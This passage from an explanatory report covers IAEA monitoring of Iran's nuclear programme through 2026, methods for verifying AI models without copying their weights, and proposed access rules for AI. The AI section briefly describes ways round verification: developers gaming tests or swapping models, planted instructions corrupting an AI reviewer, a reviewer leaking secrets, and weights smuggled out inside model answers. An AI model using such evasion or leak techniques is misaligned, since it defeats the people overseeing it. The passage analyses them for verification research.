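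Iran then moved the Karaj equipment to Natanz. The Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, quotes the IAEA as confirming that the machines were still under its seal and so could not be running. At another workshop, in Isfahan, the agency had working cameras but could not see the recordings, so it could not tell whether production had begun. The unbroken seal was more useful than the cameras because inspectors could check it immediately.

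### Twenty-seven cameras

On 8 June 2022, the IAEA Board of Governors censured Iran for failing to explain man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. The same day, Iran asked the IAEA to remove all equipment that its basic safeguards agreement did not require. Within days, inspectors took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter and stored them in Iran under seal. About 40 cameras that the agreement required stayed in place.

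Grossi warned that the IAEA had three to four weeks to restore the equipment, after which the loss would be a "fatal blow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The agency reasoned that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the sealed data after a short gap, but that a longer one would give Iran time to make more equipment than the agency could easily trace.

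By September, more than 12 weeks had passed. That month, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) set out what the agency would need if the deal were revived. Iran would have to hand over all its records, the IAEA would have to check whether the sealed data were complete and accurate, and inspectors would need additional powers. Even if all of that went well, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

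Ordinary inspections still gave the IAEA a detailed view of the enrichment plants. On 31 August 2022, inspectors found 46 cascades at the main Natanz plant producing uranium enriched up to 5 per cent. But they could not check how many spare centrifuges Iran had taken out of storage to replace broken ones, because Iran had removed the cameras monitoring the store. They also had to estimate how much enriched uranium was still inside the machines, since they could measure it only after the operator had taken it out. The IAEA was losing track of the equipment while Iran was producing more dangerous material, having enriched some uranium to 60 per cent since April 2021.

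### A third of the enrichment experts

In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. According to Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, they made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran and had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. Grossi called the move "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

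The Jordan Times reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the decision to refuse inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. The inspectors did not work for any of those governments. The IAEA could condemn the decision but not overturn it.

### An enrichment plant the IAEA cannot find

Iran's list of February 2021 also included the modified Code 3.1, which requires a State to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it. Iran called this measure voluntary, but the IAEA had always treated it as binding. The IAEA (2021) reported that Iran could not change the code unilaterally and that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending it.

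The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) describes Iran as the only State not applying the modified rule among those with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement. Iran has announced several new reactors since 2021 without giving the agency early design information for any of them.

The rule matters most for the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran first told the IAEA about the plant in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the IAEA cancelled the visit because Israel attacked Iran that day. The agency counts the plant among Iran's 22 declared facilities, yet in November 2026 it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. If Iran had reported the plant when it decided to build it, inspectors could have visited during construction and would at least know where it was.

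### The finding of non-compliance

On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The resolution cited Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material.

Later accounts differ on when the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) refers to findings in both 2025 and 2026. The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), recalls the finding of 12 June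 2025 and regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance, including by providing access to its declared uranium. The Board therefore made the original finding in 2025 and reaffirmed it in 2026, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions.

Iran argues that the attacks caused the failures for which the Board blames it. That cannot be true of the failures in the 2025 finding, because they all happened before the attacks began. Iran's argument is much stronger for the access it has denied since then.

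### Attack, suspension and the Cairo agreement

The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June 2025, and Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that no State could suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

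IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. It set out procedures for inspections at all declared facilities and took Iran's concerns into account. Iran agreed to report on the bombed facilities and the material in them. The model safeguards agreement allows for such a compromise in unusual circumstances.

The Cairo agreement was only partly carried out. In November, Grossi told the Board that inspections had resumed at many undamaged facilities, but that Iran had neither reported on the bombed ones nor let inspectors into them (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November, the Board demanded the missing information "without delay", and Iran ended the agreement the same day. Araghchi said the United States and the three European powers had "killed" it (Iran Daily, *Tehran decries IAEA’s ‘illegal’ resolution, vows countermeasures*).

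In early February 2026, the IAEA wrote to Iran about satellite images of regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to check the material. It also asked again to see the enrichment plant it had not yet located, and offered to examine the design papers first, at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran if Iran preferred. Iran answered the first request by pointing out that both places had been attacked.

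### War, a memorandum and the Security Council

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA once more stopped its inspections. Satellite images later showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

In mid-June, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. On 23 June, Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that Tehran still refused access to the bombed facilities. A day later, Grossi said inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the details, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility during the period covered by the IAEA's next report, as the four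 Western sponsors of the next resolution told the Board in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

That resolution passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and China, Russia and Niger opposed. It asked Grossi to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The sponsors argued that the IAEA's Statute had required a referral since June 2025 and that the Board had put it off at five meetings to give Iran time. The referral imposed no new sanctions, and Russia and China could veto any that other members proposed. Fighting continued that week, when the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

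Inspectors visited Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, and Grossi told the Board in November that these were the only inspections of the quarter, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) calls Bushehr the only facility inspected since June 2025, but inspectors also visited undamaged sites that autumn. The IAEA urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return.

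Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that as of 7 December 2026 the IAEA still had no inspectors in the country and the new supreme leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Eslami also said Iran's own experts could rebuild the damaged installations.

### The uranium and the centrifuges

The IAEA's last full estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025. The total was 9,874.9 kilograms, of which 834.4 kilograms were in forms other than uranium hexafluoride. The table covers only the uranium hexafluoride, and its last column multiplies each amount by the highest enrichment in its category.

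| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

The material in the last row causes the most concern. It contains 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. Just before the attacks, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, or 98 per cent, despite losing the extra cameras and some of their most experienced colleagues. They had estimated the other 8 kilograms from the plants' operating records.

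IAEA inspectors have verified none of Iran's enriched uranium since Iran stopped inspections. The agency's guidelines call for a check every month, so by mid-November 2026 it had missed 17 in a row. The agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has now, where it is or whether Iran is making more.

If inspectors returned, they could weigh the remaining containers and measure the enrichment. However, one significant quantity is only about 42 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium, less than a tenth of the stock. If that much were missing, Iran could say, perhaps truthfully, that it lay under rubble or that the bombing had dispersed it. Inspectors would have to excavate and take samples to find out.

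The record of the centrifuges is worse. The IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021, and it cannot say how many Iran has. The two gaps make each other more serious, because uranium already enriched to 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and a small hidden plant could do it.

### Are the refusals about security?

Iran has told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats make normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The countries that attacked it had bombed facilities under IAEA inspection, and the American president was still threatening to do so again. IAEA member States have declared in a General Conference resolution that attacking peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. Anyone planning another strike would want to know where the surviving uranium is, so Iran has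 a stronger reason to hide its location than most hosts have to protect their secrets.

Iran also distrusts the IAEA, which it has accused of leaking information that helped its enemies. In November 2026, it complained to the agency that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances of confidentiality. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said blaming his country for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Iran's foreign ministry considers the Board biased for demanding access without mentioning the bombing.

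The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it. The UK government (2026) told the Board, on behalf of the four Western powers, that no technical or nuclear safety reason keeps inspectors out. That statement addresses the claim that the sites are too dangerous to enter, but not the fear that an inspector's report would help someone choose a target.

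Iran's treatment of other facilities weakens its case. The IAEA confirmed that the June 2025 attacks had left 13 of the 22 declared facilities unaffected, including three at Bushehr. In the months before the June 2026 report, inspectors had no access to the other ten, which included a waste store and several small research reactors. Yet inspectors visited Bushehr from 1 to 3 June, although Iran had reported four attacks on the site that spring. Iran could evidently host an inspection within weeks of an attack when it chose to. Iran has also promised to resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that verification must form part of a diplomatic agreement, which makes access a bargaining chip as well as a security risk.

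### What better rules could have saved

Iran tied the release of the recordings to sanctions and the removal of the 27 cameras to a vote in Vienna. It had accepted monitoring under the nuclear deal for five years, and it did not remove the cameras to protect a design. Covering more equipment or blurring the pictures would therefore not have changed its mind. Managed access could do even less about the attacks of 2025 and 2026 or the law suspending cooperation.

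Better arrangements could have limited some of the damage. If the two sides had regularly sent an encrypted copy of the Karaj recordings to another site, with each side holding part of the key, the recordings would have survived the attack that destroyed a camera. An agreed release date would have made the escrow less dependent on American policy, although Iran might then have refused to sign. The right to reject inspectors without giving a reason is a weakness in the rules. The IAEA could propose a limit on how many specialists a State may remove in a year, which would still let a host exclude someone it suspected of spying.

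The hardest case is the uranium Iran may have moved since June 2025, because its location is both a legitimate secret and a possible violation. A host can cover a centrifuge and still show inspectors the pipes, but it cannot let them weigh a container without letting them near it. Iran could start by letting inspectors read documents in Tehran without taking them away, much as the IAEA proposed for the Isfahan plant. Inspectors would eventually have to visit the uranium, and the IAEA cannot guarantee that nobody will bomb the site afterwards.

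## How can an inspector test an AI model without being able to copy its weights?

Stocktaking can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but not that an AI model has been copied, because the original stays where it was. The part worth copying is the model's weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, has 400.7 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 800 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary disk.

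Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. A stolen centrifuge drawing is less immediately useful because the thief still has to build the machine.

An inspector may need to check whether the tested model is the one the developer has deployed, how the developer trained it, and how it behaves, for example whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to such checks. Inspectors would verify that a developer's declaration of how it uses AI chips is correct, that the declared uses follow the rules, and that the declaration is complete, with no large uses left out.

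Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that violators could evade the technical ones until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also conclude that most methods they studied need years of development. They point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, such as letting them count the chips in a data centre. The host then gives up some of its secrecy.

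The table lists the main ways to check a model without giving the inspector its weights.

| Method | What the inspector receives | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's premises | Answers, sometimes internal measurements | How the model provided for the test behaves | In use, voluntarily |
| Fingerprint of the weights | A short code | That two sets of weights are identical | Routine for files, hard to link to a live service |
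| Sealed computer | Answers or scores | That agreed software ran the test | Trials with one commercial model |
| Re-running parts of the training | Match or no match | That the training records are accurate | Research |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer and a proof | That particular weights produced the answer | Works on large models, at high cost |
| AI reviewer | An agreed answer, such as pass or fail | Properties that need judgement | Proposal |

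### Testing on the developer's premises

In the simplest test, the inspector sends the model questions over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers. But the developer can read the questions and may train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might also recognise the inspector from the questions or the internet address, and cheat on the test.

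Some evaluators get direct access to the weights for deeper tests, such as measuring or altering the signals inside a model while it runs. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as employees. Government testers also depend on developers' goodwill. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

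A tester in the developer's office is in a similar position to an IAEA inspector who reads a sensitive drawing on the host's premises. The inspector can compare the drawing with the building, but the tester sees only what the developer's computers display, so the developer could load a safer model for the visit.

### A fingerprint fixed in advance

To rule out such a swap, the developer can publish a fingerprint of the weights before the test. The fingerprint is a short code, typically 256 bits long, that a standard program called a hash function computes from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the weights. If the tested file produces the published code, it is the file that the developer fingerprinted.

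Like a stored warhead template, the fingerprint cannot show that the first item was the right one. A developer could fingerprint a harmless model, submit it for every test and serve customers a different one. Legitimate updates also change the fingerprint, so inspectors need a rule for when a new version requires a new test. The fingerprint should cover more than the weights, since hidden instructions can change how a model behaves. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a published commitment that also fixes those instructions, the number format and the rule for choosing each word.

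An inspector can check that the live service uses the fingerprinted weights by recording some of its answers and re-running the same questions through those weights on a trusted computer. Rounding can make honest runs differ slightly, so the test has to allow for small differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such test could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cruder version with 4-bit weights, using only 300 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. But the trusted computer has to hold the weights, so the two sides must agree on who guards it.

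### The sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and a tester can use one:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
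3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it, a step called attestation.
4. The developer and the tester each compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If it matches, the developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's trial of this method. The trial was the first to protect both a company's secret weights and an outsider's secret questions. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud.

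AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, and its staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own questions to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the testing. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the questions or the answers, and that neither tester could see the weights.

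Trask and colleagues report that the evaluations succeeded but publish no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure and not about the model's safety. They acknowledge gaps in the seal. Running the model using only public code would have taken Google too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Google, the inspected company, also owned the computer and helped check the seal, because its own services signed and verified the attestation.

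The trial still went much further than a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the British institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that the rehearsal used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data in place of secrets. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest working out and approving what to run. Legal agreements and code review were again the main bottleneck in 2026.

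Larger models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said such methods would have to become significantly more efficient before evaluators could use them on the most advanced models. The August trial did not show whether they are efficient enough for those models, because its model fitted on one chip.

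### Who can vouch for the chip?

An enclave does for an AI model what an information barrier does for a warhead, so it needs authentication for the inspector and certification for the developer. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), far too many to test one by one, as can be done with the parts of the warhead device that has no digital processor.

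Both sides therefore have to trust the manufacturer, which may be impossible if it is based in one of two rival States. Even an honest manufacturer can make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities revealed in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

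Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal. That is enough for the inspector, who can reject results from an altered machine, but much less useful to the developer, because a thief would have copied the weights before the developer found the broken seal.

Baker and colleagues suggest relying less on the chip by using a small, separate computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, and protects them from alteration. The developer controls the surrounding room, checks everything that leaves and can block radio signals with a metal enclosure. A hidden circuit could still record the weights, but they would have to get past the developer's safeguards to leave the room.

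### Re-running parts of the training

Testing a finished model reveals little about how the developer made it. But a treaty might, for example, forbid training on certain biological data or limit the computing power used in training. To let inspectors check, the developer could save regular snapshots of the weights during training, record the data and code used between them, and commit to digital fingerprints of these records in advance. Inspectors would then choose some intervals at random and have a trusted computing centre repeat the training from the records. If training from one snapshot produces weights very close to the next, the record of that interval is probably accurate.

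Suppose the training is divided into 1,000 intervals and inspectors re-run 20, which takes 2 per cent of the original computing effort. If the developer falsified 100 intervals, the inspectors have about an 88 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. If it falsified only ten, the chance is about 18 per cent. Inspectors can easily miss a small violation this way, as they can when they check only some of the rooms at a chemical site.

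The trusted centre has to see the weights, data and code, but it can report only whether the results match. A dishonest developer might invent records of training that never took place and still pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. Re-running the recorded training also cannot expose training that the developer left out of the records. To detect omitted training, inspectors would have to account for the chips' time by other means, such as comparing their power use with the declared work.

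A mathematical proof could in principle replace the repetition, but Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms, even though it is the one most needed for treaties. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covers took 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens, which is far less text than developers use to train large models.

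### Proving where an answer came from

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the fingerprinted weights produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip. The developer's computer turns each step of the model's calculation into equations and commits to the values in them. The checker then tests the equations at random points the developer could not predict. If the developer changed a step, the test would almost certainly fail.

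Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds for each pass through a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's FlashProve could prove passages of 1,024 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights, while hiding the weights. It ran at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. Even so, Song puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-chip system needs to read the same text.

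Solberg's own system takes 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents of computing to prove that a model with 32 billion weights produced 4,096 tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes 12 milliseconds to verify, but each proof has to include some of the weights.

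Another limitation of FlashProve and Sable is that their proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. In one test, Sable's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. An inspector could therefore hold a valid proof about a model that differs slightly from the one customers use, unless the developer also serves the whole-number version.

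Song's method instead checks random parts of the original calculation. With its default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation.

These proofs establish only which model gave an answer, however fast they become. The inspector still has to ask the right questions and judge whether the answers are dangerous.

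### An AI reviewer

A fixed list of questions may not settle whether a developer's code contains a way to switch off safety checks, or whether a model would deceive its users. Scher and Thiergart suggest using an AI system that both sides trust to do the evaluation. Inside a sealed computer, it could read the code and training records, follow up odd results and report only an agreed answer. The two sides could then erase the AI system's memory, whereas a human inspector would remember the files.

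Current models can already read code and run tests. It is harder to stop either side from corrupting the reviewer. The developer could hide instructions in its files that cause the reviewer to pass the model. The inspecting side could have trained the reviewer to leak a secret through its pass or fail results. Restricting the reviewer to one bit per test would limit the leak but would not ensure that the answer was correct. The two sides could try the reviewer on models with planted violations, but success would not rule out a trick that neither side had thought of. Scher and Thiergart consider the idea very useful but dependent on favourable advances in AI.

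### How much data may leave?

All these methods let some information out, so the developer can add a limit on the total. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the developer caps all outgoing data at one gigabyte a day. Even if a thief used the whole allowance, copying the weights would take

1,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000 days.

The model might be obsolete by then. A thief willing to accept a cruder copy could compress the weights to a quarter of their size and finish copying them in 250 days. The cap must also cover the whole site, because ten separate channels with the same allowance would cut the original 1,000 days to 100.

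A popular commercial service cannot operate under such a tight cap. Rinberg and colleagues consider a site that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, where someone who hid the weights in the model's answers could steal a one-terabyte model in a day. Their defence re-runs answers and looks for words that the model was unlikely to choose. In their tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic available for hidden data. For the site they consider, that would be under 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

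Neither defence stops someone from learning from the model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a second model on the first model's outputs, which can pass on some of the first model's abilities without any weights leaving the building. One gigabyte of text is roughly 250 million tokens, so a cap that protects the weights for years could still let out a large training set every day.

An inspection can use a far lower limit. If each test returns only pass or fail, 10,000 tests release 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. Letting a tester read a few thousand full answers would also add little risk for a developer that already sells millions of them. The risk is greater if the tested version of the model has no safeguards, because its answers could contain dangerous knowledge that the public service withholds.

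## Which treaty access rules have been proposed for AI, and do they fit?

A sealed computer helps a foreign inspector only if a rule obliges the host to allow its use. Researchers have proposed versions of several nuclear and chemical access rules for AI, but Ansari says the international proposals are at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The rules suit data centres and chips fairly well but the models themselves much less well.

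### Agreed points and surprise visits

The strategic points at a nuclear plant are places where inspectors can measure uranium. The nearest equivalents in a data centre are the power supply, the racks of chips and the network links between them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar form of access. Governments would first require companies to report their large data centres. Auditors would then receive regular, anonymised reports on how operators use the largest centres, and inspectors could later check that the chips match the reports and have not been tampered with. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and eventually hold trial inspections of its own.

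Operators already collect some of the evidence. Ansari notes that billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long, and that software trained on signs such as power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. Even honest operators would face many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 computing jobs are AI training and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of both training and other jobs, it will flag about 48 real cases and 48 false ones. Inspectors would have to ask about all of them, and each question could involve a customer's secrets.

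*Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues for private audits of AI companies, includes short-notice physical inspections. It has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The inspections belong to the highest level, which is a goal rather than current practice.

Short notice works better for hardware than for software. The IAEA can give two hours' notice before entering a second building on a nuclear site, which is too little time to remove 10,000 chips unnoticed. But a developer that keeps its weights encrypted can make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the key, and this leaves no trace comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors look for on walls. Inspectors would therefore need records that the developer had committed to before the visit.

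### Random checks on chips

Belfield describes a random check, proposed by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in 2023, that needs no site visit. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to chips chosen at random. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with a training run that the operator has not reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the calculation.

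Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for training. An auditor who challenges 300 chips has about a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the 1,000. If the operator secretly uses only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26 per cent, but repeating the check daily for a week raises it to 88 per cent. Inspectors at a chemical site cannot repeat their search as easily. The percentages assume the operator cannot pause the secret work to answer a challenge.

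The check covers only chips that the auditor knows about. Belfield therefore proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, listing it in a registry and auditing a random selection to see whether the chips are where they should be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to a global registry that tracks chips from production to use, and cites the IAEA and the OPCW as models.

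Chips could also count their own calculations. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip contains 10,000 small security blocks that stop it from working once it has used up its permitted amount of computing. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100 chip. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common enough, or five and a half to eight years in all.

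### Challenge inspections and inspectors' secrets

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence includes challenge inspections, which would suit a suspected secret data centre. According to Ansari, infrared images can reveal such a site by its heat, so a government could name the building without exposing a spy. An inspection could then help to settle whether the computers were training an AI model or simulating the climate, which the heat would not show. It would be much harder to investigate a small set of weights suspected to be stolen, because the accuser would have to know which building held the copy. Governments might also hesitate to request these inspections, as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

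Confidentiality duties would have to cover different secrets from those a sealed computer protects. Nobody can memorise 400 billion weights, but an inspector could remember a training method that a company spent years developing. The EU AI Act requires officials and the experts who work for them to protect trade secrets, including source code. An international inspectorate could adopt similar rules, along with the OPCW's lasting duty of secrecy for former staff.

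Choosing the inspectors would be harder, because in a dispute between the United States and China, the OPCW's ban on inspectors from either country would exclude many of the people who best understand how companies train the most advanced models.

### What evaluators may do under national law

National laws and bills already provide for outside evaluators, though not for foreign inspectors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a fourth proposal, which Anthropic has shown to lawmakers. The table compares these proposals with existing law and a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House.

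| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role of outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors, but the law gives assessors no right of entry |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies hire their own external auditors |
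| Anthropic's draft | Shown to lawmakers | Registered private evaluators check the company and its models, and report certain imminent risks to the government within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent organisations verify models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organisations verify models, which need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before internal or external use |

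In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California applies SB 53 to influence AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Congress had also received an earlier proposal for private verification. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists "independent verification organization" among the defined terms.

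President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls the accord nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

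An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would remove the most obvious incentive, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again may still be lenient.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would give evaluators the strongest position of the American proposals. Its sponsors released the discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that models would have to meet government safety standards and that the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Emergency powers to halt a model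 would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

The sponsors' earlier outline promised companies due process as well as strong oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An evaluator based inside the company would see far more than a visiting inspector, so any such law needs its own managed-access rules. These would have to specify, for example, whether evaluators can access the model weights and what they can take out of the building.

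Even a strict national system differs from treaty inspection. A national regulator can fine a company or take it to court, and the company's secrets stay within the country. Under a treaty, the government itself may be suspected of breaking the rules. China would have little reason to trust a safety report that American officials wrote about an American company, especially if those officials wanted the company to win a race with China. National evaluators could still prepare the records that foreign inspectors check, much as governments keep the nuclear accounts that the IAEA verifies.

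### How an AI data centre resembles a nuclear plant

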